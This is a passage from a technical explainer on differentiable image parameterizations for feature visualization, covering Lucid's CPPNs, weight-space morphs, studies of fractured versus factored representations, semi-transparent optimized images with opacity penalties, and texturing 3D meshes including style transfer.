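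*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) replaced the viewer with a classifier, using evolution and gradient ascent to find images that the classifier would label with high confidence. The classifiers were trained on either ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, or MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Some of the resulting images were unrecognizable to people, but the classifiers labeled them with 99.99% confidence. Some of these were noise, while others came from CPPNs and had clean, regular patterns. So a coordinate network can remove the noise from an optimized image without making the image resemble its label.

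The same three researchers later used a very similar search to produce images that people often did recognize. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, describes the method, which relies on an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The program stores the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It repeatedly picks a stored image at random, mutates its CPPN, scores the result for every class, and saves it for each class where it beats the stored image. A mutated version of the best bubble image can therefore become the best basketball image. Some of the resulting images won an award at a university art show.

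Lehman and colleagues extended this search to 3D objects:

1. A CPPN takes each point of a 20 × 20 × 20 grid and returns a density and a color.
2. An algorithm called marching cubes wraps a surface around the region where the density exceeds a threshold.
3. A rendering engine draws the object from six directions, 45 degrees apart, with a slight tilt in every other view.
4. A version of GoogLeNet classifies the six pictures, and the program multiplies the six confidences for each class.

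Multiplying the confidences penalizes an object that looks right from only some directions. Six confidences of 0.9 give a score of 0.53, but if one drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06. The lighting, the shininess of the material and the background color also evolve, because GoogLeNet was trained on photographs and may label a shape as a fish only against a blue background. A high score therefore can't be credited to the shape alone. In a user study, Lehman and colleagues found a link between the classifier's confidence and people's ability to recognize the objects. This is better evidence of recognizability than a gallery of selected objects, but it doesn't explain what any part of the classifier responds to.

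They used evolution because they saw no natural way to pass gradients through the rendering engine. Evolution needs only a score for each object, but computing that score takes 8,000 evaluations of the CPPN, six renderings and six runs of the classifier, and it doesn't show which weights to change. Backpropagation would show how to change all the weights at once, but it requires every step to be differentiable.

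Researchers then began to combine the two approaches. Fernando and colleagues introduced the differentiable pattern-producing network in 2016, according to Dean and Cheney's *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*. The network's wiring evolves, while gradient descent sets its weights. Two years later, Mordvintsev and colleagues dropped evolution.

### The CPPN in Lucid

Lucid's CPPN has fixed wiring, with two coordinates as its input and three colors as its output. It works as follows:

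1. The coordinates $x$ and $y$ each run from $-\sqrt{3}$ to $\sqrt{3}$ across the image. Evenly spaced values over this range have a standard deviation of about 1, which suits the scale of the random starting weights.
2. Eight hidden layers follow, each with 24 units. A unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs plus a bias, takes $u = \arctan(z)$, and passes on two values, $u/0.67$ and $u^2/0.6$. The divisors give both values a typical size of about 1.
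3. Three output units, one each for red, green and blue, apply a sigmoid to their weighted sums.
4. The program applies this same network at all 50,176 pixel positions.

Because each unit passes on two values, every layer after the first has 48 inputs. That gives the following number of parameters:

| Part of the network | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hidden layer | 2 × 24 | 24 | 72 |
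| Seven further hidden layers | 7 × 48 × 24 | 7 × 24 | 7 × 1,176 = 8,232 |
| Output layer | 48 × 3 | 3 | 147 |
| Total | | | 8,451 |

A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, about 18 times as many.

The squared value introduces symmetry because $u$ and $-u$ have the same square. Any pattern that later layers compute from $u^2$ alone therefore appears on both sides of the line where $u = 0$. This line is straight in the first hidden layer but can curve in deeper layers.

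The output weights start at zero, so every pixel starts at the sigmoid's midpoint and the image is a uniform gray. The zeros also block the gradient from reaching the hidden layers, so the first step changes only the 147 output parameters. The first faint picture is therefore a mixture of the 48 patterns that the random hidden layers produce. All the weights change from the second step onward.

The optimizer is Adam with a learning rate of about 0.005, and a typical run takes 512 steps. The example code uses none of the random shifts and rotations that suppress noise in other feature visualizations, but the published images are still coherent. This suggests the coordinate network's smoothness suppresses the noise, but Mordvintsev and colleagues published no matched run that optimized pixels directly to confirm it.

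The article compares its CPPN images to light paintings, which artists make by bending colored light with prisms and mirrors. This look comes partly from the CPPN. CPPNs with random weights already draw attractive abstract patterns, so a glowing band may come more from the CPPN's arctangent activations than from the channel being visualized. The article shows a few selected images without scores, so it doesn't measure how faithfully they represent a channel.

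### Depth, resolution and morphing

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* reports that deeper CPPNs draw finer detail and that the activation function strongly affects the image. The accompanying code lets readers try an absolute value, a normalized version of the rectifier (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and a version of the arctangent pair in which the squared value averages zero. The last differs from the default only by a shift and a rescaling, which the next layer's weights and biases could undo, so both can draw exactly the same images. Any difference between their results therefore comes from the optimization.

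A CPPN can draw its image at any size because it accepts any position as input. Lucid's example optimizes at 224 pixels, saves the result at 400 and redraws one image at 800. The larger image has smooth edges, whereas an enlarged photograph would be blocky or blurred. However, the classifier processed only the 224-pixel version during optimization. The CPPN interpolates the colors between those pixels, so they carry no further information about the classifier.

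The weights also provide a way to morph one image into another. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights of two optimized CPPNs, and let $t$ go from 0 to 1. Lucid draws each frame with the weights

$$\theta(t) = \big(1 + t(1 - t)\big)\big((1 - t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2\big)$$

The second factor is an ordinary weighted average. The first enlarges the weights by up to 25% at the midpoint, probably because averaging shrinks them. The average of two equally large, unrelated lists of random numbers is about 71% as large as either list, and the extra factor raises this to about 88%. During the morph, shapes bend and flow across the whole picture, whereas averaging the pixels would fade one image into the other.

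### Smoothness, Fourier features and sine activations

The CPPN receives almost the same input for neighboring pixels. In a row of 224 pixels, $x$ changes by only 0.0155 from one pixel to the next. To make one pixel fairly dark (0.27) and its neighbor fairly bright (0.73), the network has to turn this into a difference of 2 before the sigmoid, an amplification of about 130. With the random starting weights, a hidden layer amplifies small differences by only about 5%. Lucid's network has nine sets of weights between input and output, so each would have to amplify by a factor of about 1.7 on average. A network with three hidden layers has only four sets, and each would have to amplify by a factor of about 3.4. This helps explain why deeper networks produce fine detail more easily.

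The preconditioner $JJ^\top$ also favors smooth images. Its entry for two pixels measures how similarly they respond to changes in the weights, and nearby pixels respond almost identically. Coarse changes therefore add up and fine ones nearly cancel, as with Fort and Whitaker's stacked layers. Mordvintsev and colleagues saw this in their videos of the optimization, where the major shapes appear first and the details later.

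For feature visualization this bias toward smooth images is often welcome, but for copying a photograph it is a handicap. In 2020, Tancik and colleagues addressed it with Fourier features, which replace the position $p$ with a set of waves before the network receives it:

$$\gamma(p) = \big(\sin(2\pi B p), \; \cos(2\pi B p)\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $B$ holds the direction and frequency of one wave. The program draws the entries of $B$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and then keeps them fixed. Two positions a distance $r$ apart now have an average similarity of about $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 r^2}$, so $\sigma$ determines how far apart two pixels must be before the network can easily treat them differently. If the coordinates run from 0 to 1 over 224 pixels, the similarity falls to 37% at a distance of 25 pixels when $\sigma = 2$ and 5 pixels when $\sigma = 10$.

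SIREN, which Sitzmann and colleagues also introduced in 2020, uses a sine as the activation function in every hidden layer. It scales the sine so that it can oscillate quickly across the image, and it uses starting weights that keep a deep network trainable. CPPNs had included sine among several activations since Picbreeder.

Dean and Cheney measured the effect of Fourier features on CPPNs. They evolved networks to copy five small target images, four of them from Picbreeder, and scored the copies with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a trained network's activations. The scores below are averages over 40 runs of each method, and higher is better.

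| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Evolution alone | 0.44 |
| Evolution with Fourier features | 0.43 |
| Evolution with gradient descent on the weights | 0.62 |
| Evolution with both | 0.71 |

Fourier features slightly hurt evolution but clearly helped once gradient descent set the weights. Dean and Cheney point out that the 64 added features bring too many extra weights for random mutation to tune. The gradient methods had some advantage in the scoring because they directly optimized LPIPS, which was also the test metric. But this applies to both gradient rows, so it doesn't explain the rise from 0.62 to 0.71.

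A network that copies a target more accurately won't necessarily produce better feature visualizations, because a channel objective doesn't specify which fine detail belongs in the picture. Raising $\sigma$ is like lowering the power of $k$ in the Fourier parameterization, since both make fine patterns easier to produce, whether or not they are useful.

In early 2021, Ryan Murdock trained a SIREN by adjusting its weights until its image had a high CLIP score for the user's phrase. This has the same structure as the Lucid demonstration, but it optimizes the image to match a phrase rather than activate a channel. Later text-to-3D systems similarly optimize neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which are coordinate networks that take positions in space.

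### Two networks for the same skull

Since a CPPN's weights determine the whole image, changing them can reveal how the network builds it. Kumar and colleagues changed the weights in pairs of networks that produce the same image. One network in each pair evolved on Picbreeder, and the other learned the image by gradient descent.

They first rearranged each evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes, because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train the skull network's original wiring. They then gave the layered version new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the evolved image, using all 256 × 256 pixels at every step. The skull from the trained network looks the same as the evolved one.

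The two networks differ internally. A hidden neuron's activations over all pixel positions form an image, so Kumar and colleagues could display every neuron. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' images are a patchwork of irregular, high-frequency patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output.

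Kumar and colleagues also swept individual weights, changing one in small steps while holding the others fixed. In the evolved networks, one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, another makes the skull wink, and a third swings the apple's stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks mostly smear the picture and break its symmetry. They say the trained networks have a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity several times, and entangled because a single weight affects features that should be separate. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

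A meaningful direction may combine several weights, so the trained network might have the same order in a different coordinate system. To test this, Kumar and colleagues recombined each layer's neurons into the patterns that account for most of the variation, but these looked only slightly more orderly. They also swept random combinations of weights, which still distorted the trained skull but changed the evolved one in sensible ways. Networks with plain rectifiers were also fractured.

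The printed sweeps were selected to show both kinds of network at their best, but the full set is online. A larger limitation is that the study covers only three images, all originally produced by evolved networks. Each was therefore certain to have a compact, symmetric solution, while an arbitrary photograph might not have one. The two kinds of network also differ in much more than the optimizer. Picbreeder's networks grew from tiny ones, and people chose the parents without a fixed target. The skull's ancestors had become symmetric long before they looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced much more bloated networks than the originals. That suggests the fixed target is a cause, rather than gradients as such.

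Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have fractured representations too, though their evidence is indirect. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but it could have learned either one general method for adding or more special cases.

### Replies and later tests

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms: two networks can produce the same observed outputs but respond differently when someone intervenes on their parts, for example by sweeping a weight. Most replies, however, have been experiments on the same few Picbreeder images.

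Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, asked whether gradient descent can produce orderly networks if the architecture is right. They alternated between pruning and retraining, removing one of any two neurons in the same layer whose activation patterns were very similar. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons had much clearer symmetry. Three standard pruning methods did not have this effect when used to reduce the network to the same number of weights. Depth also mattered, and the best depth varied between images.

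To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. It replaces a judgment by eye with a number, but a weight that has no effect on the picture passes as easily as one that cleanly opens the skull's mouth, so the score measures robustness more directly than meaningful control.

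In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. While one network learned to draw the butterfly, a second was trained to compress each neuron's activation pattern to two numbers and reconstruct it. The first network was penalized for patterns that the second reconstructed badly. Successful runs produced more symmetric neurons than ordinary training, but the butterfly's body came out slightly worse. Results varied with the random starting weights, and the butterfly comparison relies on visual inspection. Still, these runs and the pruning results count against the idea that gradient descent always produces a patchwork.

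In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Joel Lehman and Stanley, both co-authors of the original study, tested whether the difference has practical consequences. They trained networks on only one rectangle of an image, for example around the skull's mouth. In the target, the mouth opened in stages and closed again, and after each cycle they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. Over 30 cycles, the evolved networks were damaged less than the trained ones in all four tasks of this kind. When the target was instead an X painted across one side of the skull, both kinds were badly damaged.

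The evolved networks may have had an advantage, because the four targets came from sweeping their own weights. Lehman and Stanley checked this in the mouth task and found that the weight swept to make the targets was not among those that training moved most. They also had an image-editing model make new targets, one with a differently opened mouth and one with a smaller nose. The evolved network was again damaged less, although some other edited targets worked less well. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks increased the damage in every task, even though the original weights all remained.

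### What lies between two sets of weights

These findings may apply to Lucid's morphs, which also move through weight space. Lucid's CPPNs are more like the trained skull network than the evolved one, because gradient descent optimizes a fixed architecture for a single objective. If the findings carry over, there is no reason to expect a morph's intermediate frames to be meaningful, even if they are attractive. This is an inference, because Kumar and colleagues tested neither Lucid's CPPNs nor interpolation between networks.

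The algebra of Lucid's network supports this. Reversing the signs of a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias changes its value $u$ to $-u$ but leaves $u^2$ the same. If the next layer's weights on $u$ are also reversed, the image doesn't change. But in the average of the original and altered networks, the unit's incoming weights and bias are all zero, so it contributes nothing. Two CPPNs that draw the same image can therefore have a different image halfway between them. Reordering the units within a layer causes the same problem. The middle of a morph depends partly on these arbitrary signs and orderings, which the random starting weights largely determine.

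Aligned interpolation optimizes every frame to activate a specified mixture of two channels, whereas a CPPN morph has only its two endpoints optimized. A shape that appears halfway through the morph may activate both channels, one or neither, and finding out would require running the classifier on that frame.

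## Demonstrations with semi-transparent images

Pixels, Fourier coefficients and coordinate networks all give a color to every point of a rectangular image, whether or not that point affects the neuron or channel being visualized. This makes an image optimized for a single neuron hard to interpret. If it shows an ear surrounded by fur and green streaks, the neuron may respond strongly to the ear and barely to the streaks, but the picture doesn't show this difference. Images for whole channels mostly avoid this problem because copies of one pattern fill them.

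The fourth demonstration in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lets the unimportant parts of the image become transparent.

### Blending with a random background

A semi-transparent image stores each pixel's opacity $\alpha$, from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque), in a fourth channel called the alpha channel. The classifier receives the blend of color $c$ and background $b$ introduced earlier:

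$$x = \alpha c + (1 - \alpha) b$$

If $g$ is the classifier's gradient at that pixel, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial c} = \alpha g, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha} = g \cdot (c - b)$$

Opacity rises where the image's own color serves the objective better than the background does. The color gradient shrinks as the opacity $\alpha$ falls, so a nearly transparent pixel changes color slowly and a fully transparent one doesn't change color at all.

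Optimizing against a single fixed background can't determine opacity, as the earlier example with black and white backgrounds showed. Mordvintsev and colleagues point out that this is the same as optimizing an ordinary image and cutting out the areas that match the background.

Mordvintsev and colleagues instead drew a new random background at every step, so an area can stay transparent without loss only if what shows through hardly affects the target's response. They tried photographs and several kinds of noise, found no meaningful difference as long as the backgrounds were random enough, and settled on smooth Gaussian noise.

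### Why the image turns opaque

Random backgrounds allow transparency but don't encourage it. Averaged over many backgrounds, the opacity gradient is roughly $g \cdot (c - \bar{b})$, where $\bar{b}$ is the average background color. If a brighter pixel would help the objective even slightly, the optimizer pushes $c$ toward 1 while $\bar{b}$ stays near 0.5, so the opacity gradient is positive. The same happens if a darker pixel would help. Given enough steps, every pixel with any consistent influence becomes opaque, and Adam can speed this up because it takes steps of similar size for weak and strong gradients.

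Mordvintsev and colleagues fixed this by changing the objective. Let $m$ be the mean opacity of the image. The new objective is

$$f_{\text{new}} = f \cdot (1 - m)$$

They describe it as balancing the original objective against reducing "the mean transparency", but they clearly meant opacity, which is what the formula penalizes.

For example, an image with an objective of 10 and a mean opacity of 0.5 scores $10 \times (1 - 0.5) = 5$. Making more of it opaque might raise the objective to 12 and the mean opacity to 0.7, but the score would fall to $12 \times (1 - 0.7) = 3.6$. At that opacity, the objective would have to exceed 16.7 to improve the original score.

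With $N$ pixels, the product rule gives the gradient for the opacity and color of pixel $i$:

$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{new}}}{\partial \alpha_i} = (1 - m)\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} - \frac{f}{N}, \qquad \frac{\partial f_{\text{new}}}{\partial c_i} = (1 - m)\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_i}$$

So a pixel becomes more opaque only if

$$N \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} > \frac{f}{1 - m}$$

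With $f = 10$, the right-hand side is 20 at a mean opacity of 0.5, 33 at 0.7 and 100 at 0.9. At 0.9, the color gradient is also a tenth of its usual size, so the optimizer mostly reduces opacity until the image is more transparent again.

Only percentage changes in $f$ matter. Multiplying $f$ by 100 doesn't change the best opacity, so there is no penalty weight to tune for each neuron. But the formula assumes that $f$ is positive. A class's raw score can be negative, and then the product increases with opacity. With $f = -10$, raising $m$ from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the product from $-5$ to $-3$.

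The formula also biases the size of the opaque area. If the original objective grows in proportion to the opaque fraction of the image, $m$, the score is proportional to $m(1 - m)$, which peaks when half the image is opaque. For a pattern that gains nothing beyond 10% of the image, the opaque area stops at 10%, but for one that keeps gaining up to 80%, it still stops at 50%. In this simplified case, the opaque area shows the correct size of a small feature but understates the size of a large one.

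### The background experiments

An accompanying notebook, *Background experiments for Generation of Semi-Transparent Patterns*, tests whether a smarter choice of background would help. It uses three GoogLeNet channels, one in mixed4b and two in mixed4d, and optimizes some of the backgrounds along with the image. An adversarial background changes to lower the channel's activation, and an allied background changes to raise it. At each step the classifier processes two copies of the blended picture. The gradient from one copy reaches only the foreground and its opacity, and that from the other reaches only the background.

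Each channel gets seven backgrounds. One is random noise, and the other six are an adversarial and an allied version of each of three types: a full image, a randomly shifted image and a single flat color. Each run takes 512 steps.

In the notebook, adversarial backgrounds worked, but apparently no better than random ones. The researchers had weakly expected them to narrow down which parts of the foreground need to be opaque, but found no particularly interesting dependence on the background and call this, in a sense, a null result. Adversarial backgrounds also seemed to make areas near the object opaque. That makes sense, because harmful patterns in the background lower the activation most when they are close to the object, and opaque pixels block them. The opaque area then includes places where a bad background would lower the activation as well as places where the foreground raises it.

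The null result is weak evidence that the background doesn't matter, because the authors judged the images by eye and the setup limited how much the images could differ. Instead of using the product above, the notebook subtracts $10{,}000\,(m - 0.25)^2$ from the objective, which pulls the mean opacity $m$ very strongly toward 0.25. Even if the objective rose at a rate of 100 per unit of mean opacity, $m$ would settle at only 0.255. The backgrounds could therefore change where the opaque pixels were, but barely how many there were. The first experiment also optimized whole channels, for which transparency reveals the least.

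Another difficulty was that ears and other landmarks appeared in different places in each image. A second experiment tried to fix this with the shared parameterization from aligned interpolation. The first attempts made the images nearly identical, perhaps because the shared part was too strong, and the authors didn't pursue the idea much further.

In later Lucid code, transparency is optional. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that draws small images for many combinations of activations, can blend these images with random backgrounds but has no penalty on opacity. When it displays a result on black, a fully transparent pixel keeps 20% of its brightness, so no part of the image disappears completely. The notebook turns transparency off for the final atlas.

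### Opacity maps from gradients

The alpha channel adds parameters and changes the objective. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, obtained an opacity map without doing either. Their method is MACO, which optimizes only phases, and backpropagation has to compute the pixel gradient on its way to them. The program stores these pixel gradients and combines them at the end. In the pseudocode in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the opacity map is the sum of their absolute values over all steps:

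$$\alpha = \sum_n \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n} \right|$$

Here $x_n$ is the image at step $n$. Pixels with large gradients throughout the run become opaque, and the others fade. The map doesn't affect the optimization, so it can't push the image toward a smaller or simpler pattern. It depends on every step of the run, including early ones when the image was still mostly noise. A running sum also has no natural maximum, so whoever displays the map has to choose a scale, which determines how much of the image looks opaque.

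Fel and colleagues tested whether the map helps people. Participants looked at two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one that would activate a class unit more. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.0 times as high with MACO images that used the map, and 2.5 times as high with MACO images that didn't, as with no visualization. The difference between the two kinds of MACO image was not statistically significant. The map may still help in other tasks, but this one was a fair test because the answer depends on which part of the object matters.

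*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses the same kind of map for a different reason. Its method adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from real photographs, instead of maximizing an activation. Irrelevant areas hardly change during the optimization and remain noise, so the method hides them using accumulated gradients. These are gradients of the mismatch with the photographs, so the map shows where the optimizer changed the image to reduce that mismatch. For a neuron inside the network, this could include background that often accompanies the feature, such as grass around an animal. The method reduces this risk by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron.

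### Masks optimized against a diffusion model

An alpha channel can also select part of an existing photograph. *Peekaboo* (Burgert, Ranasinghe et al., 2022) keeps the photograph fixed and optimizes only its opacity to find the region that a caption describes. Each step blends the photograph with a random flat color and adds noise to the result. A frozen diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, then predicts that noise, guided by the caption. The prediction error supplies the gradient, a technique called score distillation sampling. Keeping the whole photograph would also satisfy the caption, so the loss includes 0.05 times the sum of all opacities.

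Burgert and colleagues compared several parameterizations of the mask on photographs with a single main subject, using only the name of the subject's class as the caption. The score is the area shared by the mask and the annotated object, divided by the area that either one covers.

| Parameterization of the mask | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| None (the whole image counts as the mask) | 0.281 |
| One value per pixel | 0.340 |
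| Coordinate network with Fourier features | 0.454 |
| Coordinate network, smoothed along color edges | 0.470 |
| One value per pixel, smoothed along color edges | 0.520 |
| One value per pixel, smoothed along depth edges | 0.551 |

The smoothing is part of the parameterization and happens at every step. It averages opacity over nearby pixels of similar color, or of similar depth as estimated by another network. The objective is the same in every optimized row, so the differences come from the parameterization. However, much of the gain comes from edges in the photograph or from the depth network, so a higher score doesn't mean that the mask describes the diffusion model more faithfully.

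The masks also reflect associations the diffusion model has learned. In one photograph of a bald man, the mask included arms that aren't visible. For "Emma Watson", the mask covered her face and body but not her dress. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the face is more essential to the prompt, since someone else could wear the same dress.

They also optimized colors and opacity together to generate transparent images from text, such as a globe or an avocado-shaped armchair. Newer systems can do this without optimizing each image separately. *AlphaAnything* (2026) adapts pretrained image generators to produce opacity along with color. The blending formula causes a difficulty here too, because the color of a fully transparent pixel has no effect on the blended picture. This leaves the training target undefined there, so *AlphaAnything* fills these areas with colors spread from the foreground.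 Opacity from such a generator is useful for design work but, unlike an optimized alpha channel, doesn't indicate which parts of an image another network responds to.

### Importance and the strength of the penalty

If the optimization of the product objective runs to completion, pixels whose benefit exceeds the threshold become fully opaque and pixels below it become fully transparent. A pixel can settle in between only if its benefit exactly equals the threshold, so all the partly transparent pixels have the same marginal benefit. The gradient therefore gives no reason to think that a pixel with 70% opacity matters more than one with 40%. In practice, an intermediate opacity may just mean that the run stopped early.

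The extent of the opaque area is partly the experimenter's choice, because the penalty sets the threshold. When Burgert and colleagues generated an image of french fries, a stronger penalty produced fewer fries and no penalty produced more than usual. With photographs, too strong a penalty could make the whole image transparent, and too weak a penalty let in a lot of background.

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) had already raised this objection to masks on photographs. A penalty adds two different kinds of quantity, a network's response and an area, and there is no clear way to compare masks made with different weights. They instead fixed the area, found the mask of that size that gave the highest response with everything else blurred, and repeated this for areas from 5% to 80% of the image. For one photograph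 of a porcupine, keeping the best 15% gave a higher score than the whole image. This result depends on using blur to remove content, but not on a penalty weight. The Lucid notebook's pull toward 0.25 comes close to fixing the area, but at only one value. Repeating it at several values would show how much opacity a neuron's image needs.

A mask can carry information about the network even when a penalty affects its size. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) optimized masks that preserve a network's output when the rest of the photograph is replaced with distorted and blurred copies of it. Masks from repeated runs on one network had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with only 0.27 to 0.33 between masks from a vision transformer and a convolutional network. Neither the penalty weight, which was the same throughout, nor random variation between runs can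 explain this difference.

Trędowicz and colleagues interpret their masks as regions sufficient to preserve the output, given that particular replacement content, and not as maps of importance. The two can differ when an image contains the same evidence twice. For example, if either of two eyes is enough to activate a neuron fully, a penalized mask will keep one and make the other transparent.

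## Demonstrations with textures on 3D meshes

The last two demonstrations in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* optimize the colors on the surface of a 3D object, but the classifier still receives 2D images of it.

### Meshes, texture images and UV maps

Graphics programs usually store an object's shape as a triangle mesh, a set of points in space (vertices) connected by triangles. The surface colors come from a separate flat image, the texture, whose pixels are called texels. A UV map gives each vertex a position $(u, v)$ in the texture, so every triangle on the object has a matching triangle in the texture. To color a point inside a triangle, the renderer takes a weighted average of the three corners' texture positions. If the corners are at (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), and the point's weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its color comes from the texture at (0.25, 0.3).

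A closed surface can't lie flat without cuts, and flattening a curved one also stretches it. UV maps therefore usually divide an object's surface into patches, like the pieces of a sewing pattern, and pack them side by side into the texture.

The obvious way to make a texture is to optimize a flat image as usual and wrap it around the object. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe three flaws in the result:

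- The pattern breaks at the cuts. Two points on either side of a cut are neighbors on the object but may be hundreds of texels apart in the texture, so nothing makes their colors fit together.
- Patterns point in different directions. A patch may lie sideways or upside down in the texture, so an eye that is upright in the flat image may be tilted on the object.
- Patterns vary in size. If two equally large areas of the object occupy 200 × 200 and 100 × 100 texels, an eye 50 texels wide covers a quarter of the first area's width but half of the second's.

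### Sending the gradient back to the texture

The article's solution is to optimize what the camera shows instead of the flat texture. Each step works as follows:

1. The program picks a random camera position and points the camera at the center of the object.
2. An ordinary renderer draws the object from there. Instead of a color, it stores the UV coordinates of the visible surface point at each pixel of the frame, along with a 1 for the object or a 0 for the background.
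3. The program looks up the texture's color at each pair of coordinates, which produces a normal color picture.
4. The classifier processes this frame, and backpropagation computes the gradient for each of its pixels.
5. The gradient passes back through the lookup to the texels, and from there to the Fourier coefficients that describe the texture.

The coordinates from step 2 usually fall between texels, so the lookup blends the nearest four. Suppose a pixel's coordinates lie 0.25 of the way from one column of texels to the next and 0.5 of the way from one row to the next. The left column has a weight of 0.75 and the right column 0.25, while each row has a weight of 0.5. Multiplying each column weight by each row weight gives the four weights below. The brightness values are examples, and the table's last column assumes the objective has a gradient of 2 at this pixel.

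| Texel | Weight | Brightness | Contribution to the pixel | Gradient received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper left | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.75 |
| Upper right | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| Lower left | 0.375 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Lower right | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.600 | 2 |

If several pixels draw on the same texel, their contributions to its gradient add up.

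This corrects all three flaws. The two sides of a cut are next to each other in the frame, so a break in the pattern there affects the classifier just like a break anywhere else. The camera now determines which way is up and how large a pattern appears, instead of the layout of the texture.

### Why a fixed shape makes this cheap

Lehman and colleagues used evolution because it was difficult to pass gradients through a rendering engine. Keeping the shape fixed avoids this problem. The UV coordinates in a frame depend only on the mesh and the camera, which the optimizer does not change. The renderer can therefore be any standard graphics program, and only the texture lookup has to be differentiable.

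For a given view, the lookup is also linear. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write the frame as $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the texture, $b$ is the background, and each row of $M$ holds the blending weights for one pixel of the frame. As shown earlier for linear parameterizations, one step of plain gradient ascent on the texels changes the frame by $\eta M M^\top \nabla f$. For the pixel above, the diagonal entry of $MM^\top$ is the sum of the squared weights, 0.3125. A pixel that falls exactly on a texel has a diagonal entry of 1, so it responds about three times as strongly to its own gradient. These differences don't depend on the classifier, and they largely average out because they change with every new camera position.

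Lucid's example code for style transfer onto a mesh uses a texture of 1,024 × 1,024 texels and frames of 512 × 512 pixels. Each of the 262,144 pixels in a frame uses at most four texels, so a frame could use all 1,048,576 texels only if the object filled the frame and no two pixels shared a texel. In practice, each step uses far fewer, and the texture fills in over many views. According to the article, the texture can have any resolution because it doesn't depend on the number of triangles. Extra resolution is useful only if the camera comes close enough to show it. Here the camera's distance varies only between 10 and 12 units, which also keeps the patterns similar in size.

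Surfaces that no camera position reveals receive no gradient of their own, so their patches of the texture still show the random noise from the start of the run. This noise compresses badly and makes the image file larger. A fix suggested in the code's comments is to add a penalty on the texture's average brightness, which would turn the hidden patches black because nothing there opposes it.

The code also applies no lighting, so the classifier gets information about the object's shape only from its outline and from how the pattern narrows where the surface turns away from the camera. If a channel responds to shading, the shading has to be part of the texture, and the texture will look wrong once a game or modeling program adds its own lights.

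The article presents its results as 3D models, including the Stanford Bunny, a standard test object in computer graphics. Readers can rotate the models to judge whether the seams are gone. The article gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether a textured object activates a channel more than a flat image does, or whether it helps readers understand the channel better.

### Style transfer onto a mesh

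The same method can repaint an object in the style of a painting. Each step renders the object twice from the same random viewpoint, once with its original texture and once with the texture being optimized. The content loss compares these two frames, and the style loss compares the second frame with the painting. The content target changes with the viewpoint, so each step must render the original texture again.

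Lucid's example uses GoogLeNet, with one layer for content and six for style. Its losses use absolute differences, which seem to be more stable for this network than squared differences, according to a comment in the code. The example runs for 400 steps, and the code that exports finished models uses 800.

Using one view at a time causes a difficulty that flat images don't have. The style loss asks every view to match the whole painting. With Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the optimizer therefore adds stars to every side of the object, even if the other sides already have plenty. Mordvintsev and colleagues got better-looking results by comparing the painting with a running average over recent views. If $G_t$ is the Gram matrix of the view at step $t$, the average is

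$$\bar{G}_t = 0.95\,\bar{G}_{t-1} + 0.05\,G_t$$

A view's influence shrinks by 5% with each step, so the latest 20 views make up 64% of the average.

For example, suppose one entry of the Gram matrix measures how starry an image is, and its value for the painting is 1. The average so far is 1.05, and the next view shows a plain side of the object with a value of 0.6. Without the average, minimizing the style loss would tend to add stars to this side, because 0.6 is below 1. With it, the new average is $0.95 \times 1.05 + 0.05 \times 0.6 = 1.0275$, which is still above 1, so minimizing the loss would not tend to add stars there.

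Differentiating this average directly would weaken the style gradient, because the current view makes up only a twentieth of it. The content gradient would keep its full strength and dominate. The code therefore puts the following matrix into the style loss:

$$\tilde{G}_t = G_t + \text{stop}(\bar{G}_t - G_t)$$

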